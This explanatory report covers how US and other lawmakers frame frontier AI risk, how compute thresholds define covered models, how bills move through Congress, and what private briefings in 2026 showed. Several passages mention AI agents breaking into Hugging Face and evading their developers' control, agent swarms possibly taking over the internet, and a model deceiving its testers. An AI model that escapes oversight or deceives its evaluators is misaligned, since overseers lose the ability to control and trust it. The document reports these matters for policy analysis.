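# How lawmakers describe frontier AI risk and decide whether to regulate before or after harm

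## What lawmakers have to decide about frontier AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models of their time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People use them to write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The same abilities can cause harm. Legislatures in the United States, Europe and elsewhere have to judge how much, and decide whether to make rules before a large harm happens or wait until one does. Most of what they know about the danger comes from companies, researchers and campaigners who have a stake in the decision.

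Much of what the press calls AI legislation has nothing to do with frontier models. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). News reports described both Colorado's AI Act and California's SB 53 as landmark AI laws, though Colorado's deals with bias in software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and California's with catastrophes that frontier models might cause. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), prepared for a hearing in May 2025, described the harms of decision software as concrete and common, and those of frontier models as "for the moment, speculative and remote" but possibly catastrophic.

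### What makes a model "frontier"

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform many kinds of task, unlike older systems, which did one. Whether a general-purpose model is "frontier" depends on how it compares with others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies the term to models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, applies it to a model that outperforms everything that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Under either definition, a model soon stops qualifying. The California committee's examples in May 2025 were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, and none of them would qualify by the end of 2026.

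A definition that moves like this is awkward in a statute, because a company needs to know whether the law covers a model before building it. Legislators have mostly relied instead on the amount of computation used to train a model. A model is essentially a huge set of numbers, which computers adjust during training by repeatedly running examples through the model and measuring its errors. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is called "training compute". SB 53 covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The European Union's AI Act presumes a "systemic risk" above 10^25, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculated in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, an older chip,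 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. Reaching 10^26 would take roughly 10,000 of those chips a year.

Heim and Koessler also argued for using training computation as the measure. More computation has tended to produce more capable models, regularly enough that researchers speak of "scaling laws", and a more capable model can do more damage if it fails or is misused. The figure is easy to calculate. A company can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can verify it without learning the company's secrets. Since computation costs money, a high threshold also spares small firms. But Heim and Koessler wanted it used only as a first filter to pick out models for closer testing, which would then help determine what precautions a developer must take.

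Training-compute thresholds have since become a less reliable filter, because developers now get more of their improvement from further training after the main run and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but might take only 10^24 in a model that tries many answers or reasons at length. The second model would fall below both the Californian and the European thresholds. Heim and Koessler had also advised counting only the main training run, partly because later fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total. That advice is now harder to defend because reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward, after the main run) has become much more important, and California's law counts it toward the threshold.

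Lawmakers can also use measures other than computation to decide which models a law covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists the size of the developer, the cost of the model, its results on tests and the number of people who use it, and recommends choosing whichever fits the purpose of the law. If lawmakers worry about help with cyberattacks, for example, test results measure that risk more directly than computation does. But nobody can test a model or count its users before it exists, which is the main reason computation remains a first filter despite its faults.

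### Misuse and loss of control

Two dangers, misuse and loss of control, dominate the debate over frontier models. In misuse, a person deliberately uses a model to help cause harm, for instance by having it find a weakness in a hospital's network or explain how to grow a pathogen. In loss of control, an AI system acts outside the control of its developer or user, and can cause harm that nobody intended. The system may have picked up a goal in training that its developer did not want, which researchers call misalignment.

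Which rules are useful depends on whether the danger comes from a person misusing a model or from the system itself. Against misuse, a government can restrict who gets access to a model, require the developer to block dangerous requests, or prosecute the user. None of these measures helps much if the system itself is the problem, and the problem may arise inside the company before the model has any customers. In that case, the useful rules concern training, testing, and what a system can reach while it runs. The two dangers can overlap, since a person could deliberately set a system loose, but legislators can still list them separately. According to the summary from Lori Trahan's office (2026), the definition of catastrophic risk in one 2026 House bill lists help with weapons as one item and a model "evading the control of its developer or user" as another.

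Experts disagree far more about loss of control than about misuse, partly because they define the term differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves it for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that current systems could not cause this. In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly had set up, used a looser definition, a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The panel was responding to a break-in by OpenAI's agents that summer. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system, but did not predict severe loss of control. An episode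 that people manage to stop does not meet the first definition but can meet the second, so a lawmaker who hears that loss of control "has happened" or "has never happened" should ask which definition the speaker is using.

### How a description suggests a remedy

A frame is a way of describing an issue that selects what the problem is, who causes it and what the remedy should be. Suppose a man with no technical training gets an AI model to break into a hospital's computers. One could write:

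- "A criminal used an AI model to shut down a hospital."
- "An AI company released a model that could shut down a hospital."

Both sentences are true, and neither mentions a remedy, but they suggest different ones. The first mentions a criminal, so the natural responses are prosecution and better security at hospitals. The second mentions a company, which brings to mind testing before release or a lawsuit. Spotting a frame shows only that somebody has chosen which facts to put first, not that the description is false.

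### Rules before harm and rules after it

Anticipatory regulation means making rules before the harm they address has occurred, while responsive regulation means making them after harm or a clear warning. These are the ends of a range. Drug approval in the United States illustrates the anticipatory end, since a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the evidence and approved it. Most other products illustrate the responsive end, since companies can sell them without such approval and anyone they injure can sue for compensation.

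Most proposals for regulating AI fall between preventing harm and responding to it. Curl and Rozenshtein place licences, tests before release and limits on what a model can do towards the preventive end, and incident reporting and orders to remove content towards the responsive end. Liability responds to harm but also helps prevent it, because a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to avoid them. Developers pay first for preventive rules and usually pass the cost to their customers, while victims who rely on compensation bear the loss until a court acts, which may take years.

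Debates often confuse when a legislature passes a rule with when the rule applies. Congress first required companies to show that drugs were safe before sale in 1938, the year after a poisonous medicine had killed about 100 people. Congress was responding to deaths, but the rule is preventive for every new drug. SB 53 is closer to the reverse. California passed it before any catastrophe of the kind it addresses, but one of its duties, reporting "critical safety incidents", applies only after something has gone wrong. That legal category can include events that harmed nobody.

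The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma": rules made too early may be useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed.

### How a bill moves through Congress

A US federal bill begins as a draft, which its sponsors may circulate for comment before introducing it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a 269-page AI draft in June 2026, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. After introduction, the bill goes to a committee. Members may hold hearings, then meet for a "markup", where they propose amendments and vote on whether to send the bill to the full chamber, which most bills never reach. The House Science Committee's record of one markup of AI bills shows that members passed some amendments by voice vote, sponsors withdrew others, and the committee voted 29 to 0 to send the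 full House a bill on computing power for researchers.

The bill then goes to the floor, where the full chamber debates it and votes. The other chamber has to pass the same text before the president signs or vetoes it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In the Senate, most bills have also long needed 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. State legislatures work in much the same way, with the governor signing or vetoing bills.

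Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November 2026 elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That gives them a majority in both chambers, but well short of the two thirds needed in each to override a veto. President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). A federal law on frontier AI in 2027 will therefore need either his signature or many Republican votes.

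The chamber's rules give each committee a jurisdiction, the set of subjects it handles, and AI falls under several. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that grew out of the Obernolte and Trahan draft, went to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, each to consider the parts in its own field, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records. Either committee can rewrite its part or take no action on it. Framing also affects where a bill goes, since one written about weapons tends to go to members who oversee the military, and one about unsafe products to members who oversee commerce. A single special committee on AI would reduce some of this overlap, but incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one in November 2026 to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

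Federal law limits a House member to 18 permanent employees, split between Washington and the home district, and the aide who covers technology usually covers other subjects too. Few of these offices can check a claim about how a model behaves, so they depend on people who can, many of whom work for AI companies.

Lawmakers hear from experts, officials, companies and campaigners in public and in private. At a public hearing, a committee questions witnesses on the record, so journalists, rival experts and later committees can check what they said. The California committee's paper of May 2025 is a good example of preparation for a hearing. In it, staff set out the risks, the disputes and their sources for anyone to read. Private briefings for lawmakers or their staff are closed to the public. Speakers there can discuss trade secrets, security weaknesses or private doubts, but nobody outside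 the room can correct a mistake. Committees can also close a formal hearing. AP reported that lawmakers questioned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, at one private hearing and one public one in early December 2026.

### Timeline, May 2023 to December 2026

- May 2023: OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testifies at a Senate hearing on AI for the first time.
- October 2023: President Biden orders developers to report on models above 10^26 training operations.
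- August 2024: The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, an earlier frontier AI bill.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, a largely similar law.
- July 2026: OpenAI's agents break into the AI platform Hugging Face; House members introduce the FRONTIER Act.
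- September 2026: The heads of six AI and chip companies sign a voluntary accord with Trump.
- December 2026: Congress has no consensus on a frontier AI bill; Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027.

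## Recognising how politicians describe the danger

In September 2026, American politicians described the danger from AI as a catastrophe, a hoax, a faulty product and a matter of staying ahead of China. They were reacting to the same events: the break-in at Hugging Face that July, the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, and calls from AI executives for slower development. Most of what they said fits one of five frames: human extinction or loss of control, mass-casualty misuse, a race with China, present harms, and the view that the alarm is exaggerated or self-serving. A politician's frame often suggests which law they want, but people who share a fear can still want very different responses to it.

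### Extinction and loss of control

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, called AI a "runaway train" in April 2026. People who talk like this think AI is moving too fast with no one in control, so the natural remedy is to slow or stop its development. In September, Sanders cited a poll that he said showed overwhelming support for banning superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks) and for suspending AI development until clear safety standards exist. His remarks appear in Mediafax's *Majoritatea americanilor ce suspendarea dezvoltării IA*, a Romanian news report that relays The Guardian's reporting.

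John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has a similar fear but proposes a much smaller remedy. On 15 September 2026 he said that a company selling AI with the "potential to turn into an independent species, like the 'Terminator'" must have a way to shut it down immediately. He took his bill to the Senate floor the next day, but Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it, according to *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026), published by the conservative site RedState. A "kill switch" law can give control to either the company or the government. Kennedy's bill would leave the switch with the company, while Ted Lieu, a House Democrat from California, backed an AI Kill Switch Bill that would let the government shut a system down in an emergency, Mediafax reported.

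RedState reported that Paul called it "crazy" to bring rules for a whole industry to the floor and pass them in a single day. He was objecting to the speed of the process, and readers can't tell from that alone how dangerous he thinks AI is. The same is true of House Speaker Mike Johnson's argument against haste.

### Weapons and cyberattacks

In April 2024, Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator from Utah, and three colleagues proposed federal oversight of frontier models to guard against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. In this framing, the danger comes from a hostile person or government, and AI matters because it gives them skills they lacked. The oversight would cover a model's hardware, development and release, which could catch a dangerous ability before an attacker could use it. Lawmakers can support this approach without believing that an AI system could ever pursue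 a goal of its own.

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, avoids choosing between misuse and loss of control. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, he talked about AI products that "crash a hospital ER" or "shut down a bank". He would make companies liable for recklessly designing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and users liable for recklessly deploying them, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Liability under his plan would depend on whether a person was reckless, whatever the agent was doing.

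Hawley said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He complained that executives talked about the end of the world while avoiding blame for ordinary damage. His examples are harms small enough for courts to handle, with victims who can sue and measurable losses. Liability is a much weaker answer to extinction, because no one would survive to claim damages.

### The race with China

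President Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" in a post on 21 September 2026, which appears in Townhall's *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (2026). He promised to keep the American lead over China. In this frame, the danger is coming second, the cause is a rival government and anyone at home who slows American companies down, and the remedy is to build faster. Trump allowed for some control, but only after something goes wrong, when the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to".

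The framing of AI as a race predates all current models. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) examined 63 federal strategy documents on AI from 2016 to 2020. The events and statistics in them were overwhelmingly about economic benefits and geopolitical rivalry. Many mentioned ethics as a general aim, but most of the remedies were traditional, such as research funding and a larger technical workforce.

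Politicians who worry about China don't have to oppose safety rules. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that competition was no excuse for recklessness and asked for the government's help with international coordination.

### Jobs, children and communities

In October 2025, Sanders released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. A few months later, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal halt to new AI data centres. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, cite this as an example of parties starting to fight over AI and work. In this account, the danger comes from companies' decisions to replace workers or build data centres in people's towns, and the remedy is to limit those decisions.

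The label "present harms", used to set these apart from extinction, is imprecise, since the loss of 100 million jobs over a decade is also a forecast. People who live near data centres have more immediate objections. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* cites an August survey in which 75% of the public opposed data centre development in their communities. Both parties have taken an interest in children's safety online, though a bipartisan bill on it has repeatedly stalled, according to Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

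A halt on data centres would also slow the training of frontier models, so Sanders's bill is consistent with both his "runaway train" warning and his jobs report.

### Exaggeration and self-interest

On 14 September 2026, Trump posted that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX". ABC News reported that he blamed a "SICK conspiracy" that he said only China was happy about, and that he said the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) notes that Trump's adviser David Sacks had already attributed such alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials.

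Other Republicans were suspicious of the companies. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported on 23 September that Republicans on Capitol Hill were dismissing the apocalyptic warnings as a money grab, though they seemed to trust the technology. Vice President JD Vance told reporters he felt a "bit weird" about so many AI companies begging the government to regulate them, according to Financial Express' *'Fear plays into China's hands'* (2026).

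These two suspicions do not fit together well. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. If the rules would bankrupt their companies, it is unlikely that the leaders are calling for them in order to make money. A more careful charge is that companies want rules that would hurt their rivals more than themselves, which is possible but depends on the rule.

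Politicians who distrust AI companies can still disagree about the remedy. Trump concludes that no new rules are needed, while Hawley, who objects to letting the companies write the rules or escape antitrust law, concludes that they should pay for the damage they cause. A company can also profit from a warning that is true, so its motives do not show whether the danger is real.

### Probability and magnitude

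A description of severity usually combines a claim about how bad the outcome would be with a claim about how likely it is. A 1% chance of a million deaths and a certainty of 10,000 deaths have the same expected death toll, but few legislatures would treat them alike.

In September 2026, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, described both the magnitude and the probability of the danger from AI. He called the risk "catastrophic" and recalled asking Elon Musk, on his podcast the year before, how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Musk answered 10–20%, according to Mediafax. As Cruz retold it, the estimate had no time frame, and a 10% chance by 2030 is a very different warning from a 10% chance over several centuries. The word "catastrophic" alone would have conveyed much less about the magnitude, since people use it for anything from extinction to a very expensive computer failure.

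Many warnings include the size of a possible harm but not its probability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that he worried that within 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". He put the possible damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars or more, "without the necessary guardrails", as ABC News reported. The sum and the date are specific, but "could be capable" describes an ability, and Amodei gave no probability that anyone or anything would use it. His warning also applies only if the guardrails are missing. Without that condition, it becomes a forecast that will seem wrong if someone builds the guardrails and the takeover doesn't happen.

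Coxon's warning changed as other people repeated it. According to Financial Express, he said that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". In The New Republic's version, the builders had said privately that the technology could be *capable* of killing everyone, which is a claim about ability. Mediafax presented the warning as Coxon's own view and left out the builders' beliefs.

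Trump was answering the general alarm rather than Coxon in particular, and he left out the uncertainty. According to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), he wrote that the hoax was that "AI is going to take over, consume, and destroy the World". A week later he described his opponents as people saying that "AI is going to kill us". It is much easier to dismiss a claim that disaster is certain than a claim that it is possible, because doubt about the outcome is enough to defeat the first. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster also doubts that it will happen, but may still want a law.

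Poll results can also be mistaken for probabilities. Townhall reproduced a Politico finding that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. That figure is the share of people who hold this opinion, not the chance that AI will destroy humanity. The word "moderate" can't be converted into a probability either, since one person may mean 1% by it and another 30%.

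A second-hand warning is worth checking against the original sentence for the outcome, the deadline, any condition and the odds, which speakers often don't give.

### How often lawmakers use these frames

A few quotations show that politicians use each frame, but not how often they use it. Researchers have done some counting, mostly in material from before the events of 2026.

Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, searched for AI committees in all 50 US states and found 18 that had published reports. They compared the risks in those reports with those in 65 documents behind the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue drawn from the research literature. They counted any mention of a risk, however brief.

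| Risk | Share of research documents | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 13% or 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 51% | 50% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |

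The first row has two figures because the study gives 13% in its text and 16% in its results table. The higher figure is probably right, because three reports out of 18 would be 16.7% and no whole number of reports comes to 13%. Both figures are far below 57%.

The gap is harder to interpret. The research documents were bound to mention many risks, because the repository's compilers had picked them for listing risks. The state committees often had narrower jobs. Eleven wanted to help their state's economy and ten to improve government services, with some overlap. Wisconsin's was a task force on the workforce, and its members could leave out bioweapons without having judged them unlikely. Migineishvili and colleagues call the neglected dangers "low-likelihood", but they measured how often documents mention a danger, not how likely or severe it is. Most of the reports date from 2023 and 2024,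 so the 0% for AI pursuing its own goals cannot show what state lawmakers thought after the Hugging Face break-in.

The Illinois committee likened generative AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and the Massachusetts committee likened AI to the space race. Migineishvili and colleagues argue that such comparisons influence which remedies people favour. Someone who compares AI to the space race will tend to want public research money and attention to military uses, while someone who compares it to the internet will tend to want open standards and consumer rights.

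Chueri and Törnberg collected a much larger sample of 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, from January 2023 to April 2026. A keyword search in many languages found 19,411 speeches that might concern AI, and a language model then picked out 5,317 about AI and work. Its relevance labels matched a human reader's for 97.8% of the 538 speeches used as the main check. Job displacement and income insecurity made up 53.1% of the content describing a threat, followed by workplace control (19.5%), falling behind in the AI economy (14.8%) and skills gaps (12.5%).

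The 53.1% covers only speeches about work, so it doesn't show what share of lawmakers' AI fears concern jobs. A member who spoke only about extinction would not be counted. The percentages also come from an exploratory step in which software grouped similar speeches and people named the groups. Chueri and Törnberg did not use those groups in their statistical tests. They focused on lower chambers, which in the United States means the House, so the figures don't show how senators such as Sanders, Hawley and Cruz talk. The speeches also end three months before the break-in.

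A firmer result from the same study is that speakers who called AI a threat to work leaned strongly towards regulation and restriction, and those who called it an opportunity overwhelmingly favoured investment and help with adoption. Among speeches with a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left mentioned a threat, while roughly 80–86% of those from liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right speakers mentioned an opportunity. The first pattern fits the idea that how politicians describe AI shapes what they propose, but it would look the same if they chose the remedy first and then a description to suit it.

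Politicians might also pick up their frames from the public. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested this with weekly counts from 2017 to 2019 of 4.9 million public tweets tagged #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He used keywords to sort the tweets and articles into three frames: innovation, ethics and international competition. When public tweeting about AI rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure normally varies, members of Congress tweeted 22.4% more about AI that week, or about 1.5 extra tweets on an average of 6.7.

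By frame, the increase was 20.2% for innovation, 13.1% for ethics and 3.7% for competition, but the last two were not statistically distinguishable from no effect. Yet over the three years, the ethics frame went from almost none of Congress members' AI tweets to about half, and the competition frame from almost none to about a quarter. Something other than public tweeting probably caused most of that growth.

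The study is weak evidence about the general public, since people who tag their tweets #AI are an unusual group. The same news could also have prompted both the public and Congress. Schiff did not measure safety as a separate frame, so his results do not show whether public fear of extinction influenced Congress in 2026.

### When a description divides the parties

How a danger is framed can also determine who is willing to vote for a bill. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey in December 2021 as a follow-up to an earlier field experiment, and 129 took part. Of those, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties differed on remedies, with 67% of Democrats preferring formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans.

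The researchers also traced how AI bills became law in three states between 2019 and 2022. In Idaho, supporters of a 2019 bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial first presented the bill as protection against racial bias, but opponents disputed that the bias existed. The supporters then argued for transparency instead, saying the public should be able to inspect the software. They dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, and the Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

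In Illinois, a 2019 bill requiring employers to tell applicants when AI reviewed their video interviews won support from both parties, but a 2021 amendment on reporting applicants' race drew Republican opposition. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. A bill restricting facial recognition won more Republican support a year later, after six academics had supported it and the police and other users of the technology had failed to unite against it. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that AI bills divide the parties when sponsors link them to an old partisan dispute or choose a stronger legal tool, and that the choice of witnesses and policy field also matters.

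The survey's response rate was about 2%, and nobody from California or Texas took part. The case studies covered only bills that passed, so they leave out any disputes that stopped a bill from passing. The research also predates ChatGPT, and none of the bills concerned catastrophes from frontier models, so it cannot show whether talk of extinction divides the parties.

Trump's posts in September 2026 look like an attempt to make AI risk a partisan issue. Basu points out that he grouped the warnings with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. Most American politicians already have a side on those subjects. But more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). The day after Trump's "hoax" posts, Sanders and Steve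 Bannon, a Trump ally, were due to speak at the same AI conference in Washington.

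## Taking and judging private briefings

Lawmakers learn a good deal about frontier AI in private briefings, and outsiders usually have to rely on participants' accounts of what happened. On 16 September 2026, Bernie Sanders brought three AI experts to the Capitol to brief members of Congress in private. Two days earlier, the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, had demanded a classified briefing from the Trump administration.

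### Why lawmakers depend on briefings

A member of the UK House of Commons typically has three to five staff, many of whom mainly handle constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none, according to García Martínez in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Offices in the US Congress are larger but have much the same problem.

García Martínez was a policy adviser at ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. From her impressions in meetings between late 2024 and May 2025, not a survey, she estimated that 80–85% of parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for small tasks such as help with a speech. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". Lawmakers have used AI more since then. *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill are learning to love AI* (Bobic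 and Larreal, 2026) reported that Senator Angus King consulted the chatbot Claude during a hearing in April 2026 to get figures on wind and solar capacity before he questioned the energy secretary.

King could check the chatbot's answer against official energy statistics, but a member who hears that an unreleased model tried to deceive its testers has no similar source to check the claim against.

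Private briefings differ mainly in who chooses the speakers and in what members may repeat afterwards. In a classified briefing, government officials can describe intelligence and secret test results, but they choose what to present, and members can't discuss it in public. In a closed forum, party leaders usually invite many outside guests to speak to many lawmakers. Sometimes a single member calls a session with experts and may already have picked a remedy.

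Company staff also demonstrate models to lawmakers. A demonstration shows that the model can do the task at least once, but the company picks the task, and lawmakers cannot tell how many attempts failed beforehand. Campaigners often meet lawmakers one at a time and end by asking for something, such as a signature or a speech.

### The AI Insight Forums of 2023

In September 2023 Schumer, then majority leader, opened a series of nine closed meetings called the AI Insight Forums. He invited all 100 senators to the first and said afterwards that more than 60 had come, according to AP's *Tech titans have 'a very civilized discussion' with senators on artificial intelligence*. They heard almost two dozen guests, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and Bill Gates, along with civil rights groups and labour leaders. Each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, so the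 opening statements alone would take about an hour, and speakers did not have to respond to one another in them.

Schumer told reporters that everyone had raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and Musk spoke of a strong consensus. An attendee, who spoke to AP anonymously because of the forum's rules, said some companies favoured licences but IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed them. Both accounts can be true, because a company commits to almost nothing by agreeing that government should have some role, whereas a licensing law would decide who may build a model. The disagreement would have been more useful than the show of hands to anyone drafting a bill, but the public learned of it only because an attendee spoke to the press.

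Josh Hawley refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". He asked why the Senate would take advice from monopolists and then close the meeting to the public.

In May 2024 Schumer and three other senators, two of them Republicans, published a roadmap based on the forums. They called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI research and development, and left most questions of regulation to the Senate's committees. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complain that the roadmap stressed funding, had little on guardrails and mentioned data centres once. They had written to Schumer in June 2023 asking him to hold public hearings and release the briefing materials. The Senate never published a full record of the forums.

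Hickok and Rotenberg also argue that the secrecy helped defeat the AI bills of that period, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. The argument about secrecy is weak because open hearings don't reliably produce laws either. Congress held many on social media and still failed to pass the privacy standards that lawmakers said they wanted. A clearer drawback of the closed format is that nobody can now compare what the executives predicted or promised in 2023 with what their companies later did.

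Congress passed no law adding guardrails to AI development in the three years after the forums, as Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) noted. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, said in November 2026 that "there's a perception that we haven't done anything," according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. In a letter to the two candidates for majority leader, Hickenlooper (2026) proposed a select committee on AI with the power and resources to help the Senate keep up. Chris Van Hollen, one of the candidates, liked the idea. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, said taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense".

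A committee with permanent technical staff could check this year's briefing against last year's, which a single office rarely has time to do. The committee would still depend on companies and researchers for much of its information.

### Sanders's session of 16 September 2026

Sanders invited senators by letter, promising a private discussion of the Hugging Face break-in and the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. The session was to last one hour, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. He had three speakers:

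- Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 and has warned about the technology since.
- Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group.
- Ajeya Cotra was one of the independent researchers who had investigated the break-in.

Stan (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that the programme had no speaker from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Sanders also already had a bill to pause AI development, and the day before the briefing he told a conference that he would soon introduce another to ban superintelligence permanently. Tegmark's institute had organised that conference, according to WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). The experts could still be right, but members who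 attended were unlikely to hear the best case against a pause.

One Republican senator, John Kennedy, attended the briefing, when Republicans controlled the Senate. HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying NBC News, reported this and explained that there were no minutes or sworn testimony because the session was a briefing, not a hearing. Beforehand, Common Dreams had wrongly called it a hearing.

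Several lawmakers described their concerns to reporters afterwards. Senator Elizabeth Warren thought Congress was almost out of time to get real control over AI agents. Kennedy feared that AI could improve itself until it stopped being a tool and became an independent species. Representative Ted Lieu called recent events a science-fiction scenario that had happened, and Sanders said that members felt a growing urgency, according to Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*, a Turkish report that also relayed NBC's reporting.

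It is hard to tell from these comments what the briefing changed. Sanders, Kennedy and Lieu each had an AI bill before it took place. Within hours, Kennedy tried to pass the "kill switch" bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection can block, and Rand Paul objected. The experts do not appear to have prompted Kennedy, because Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had already reported his plan on the morning of 15 September. His warning about an independent species also repeated what he had said that day. The briefing may have strengthened his views, but neither the bill nor the warning is evidence that it did.

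Tegmark thought that concern was finally taking hold in Washington, according to *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026). Kennedy, who had just failed to pass his bill, told Fox News that there was "no appetite in my caucus" to do anything. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy rejected it, saying it would cause further delay, according to *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (Anews, 2026). A briefing can make a member much more worried, but that member may still be unable to persuade a party that mostly didn't attend.

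Some news outlets introduced errors when they reported Hinton's remarks. When reporters asked him how long lawmakers had to act, he replied, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He also said that many researchers now expected superintelligence in only a few years. Cumhuriyet merged the two answers, so in one passage Hinton seemed to expect superintelligence within about a year. HuffPost Greece credited Kennedy's bill to Hinton. Anyone can correct the second error from the Senate's public record, but there is no record to consult for the hour-long private briefing.

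### Schumer's demand for a classified briefing

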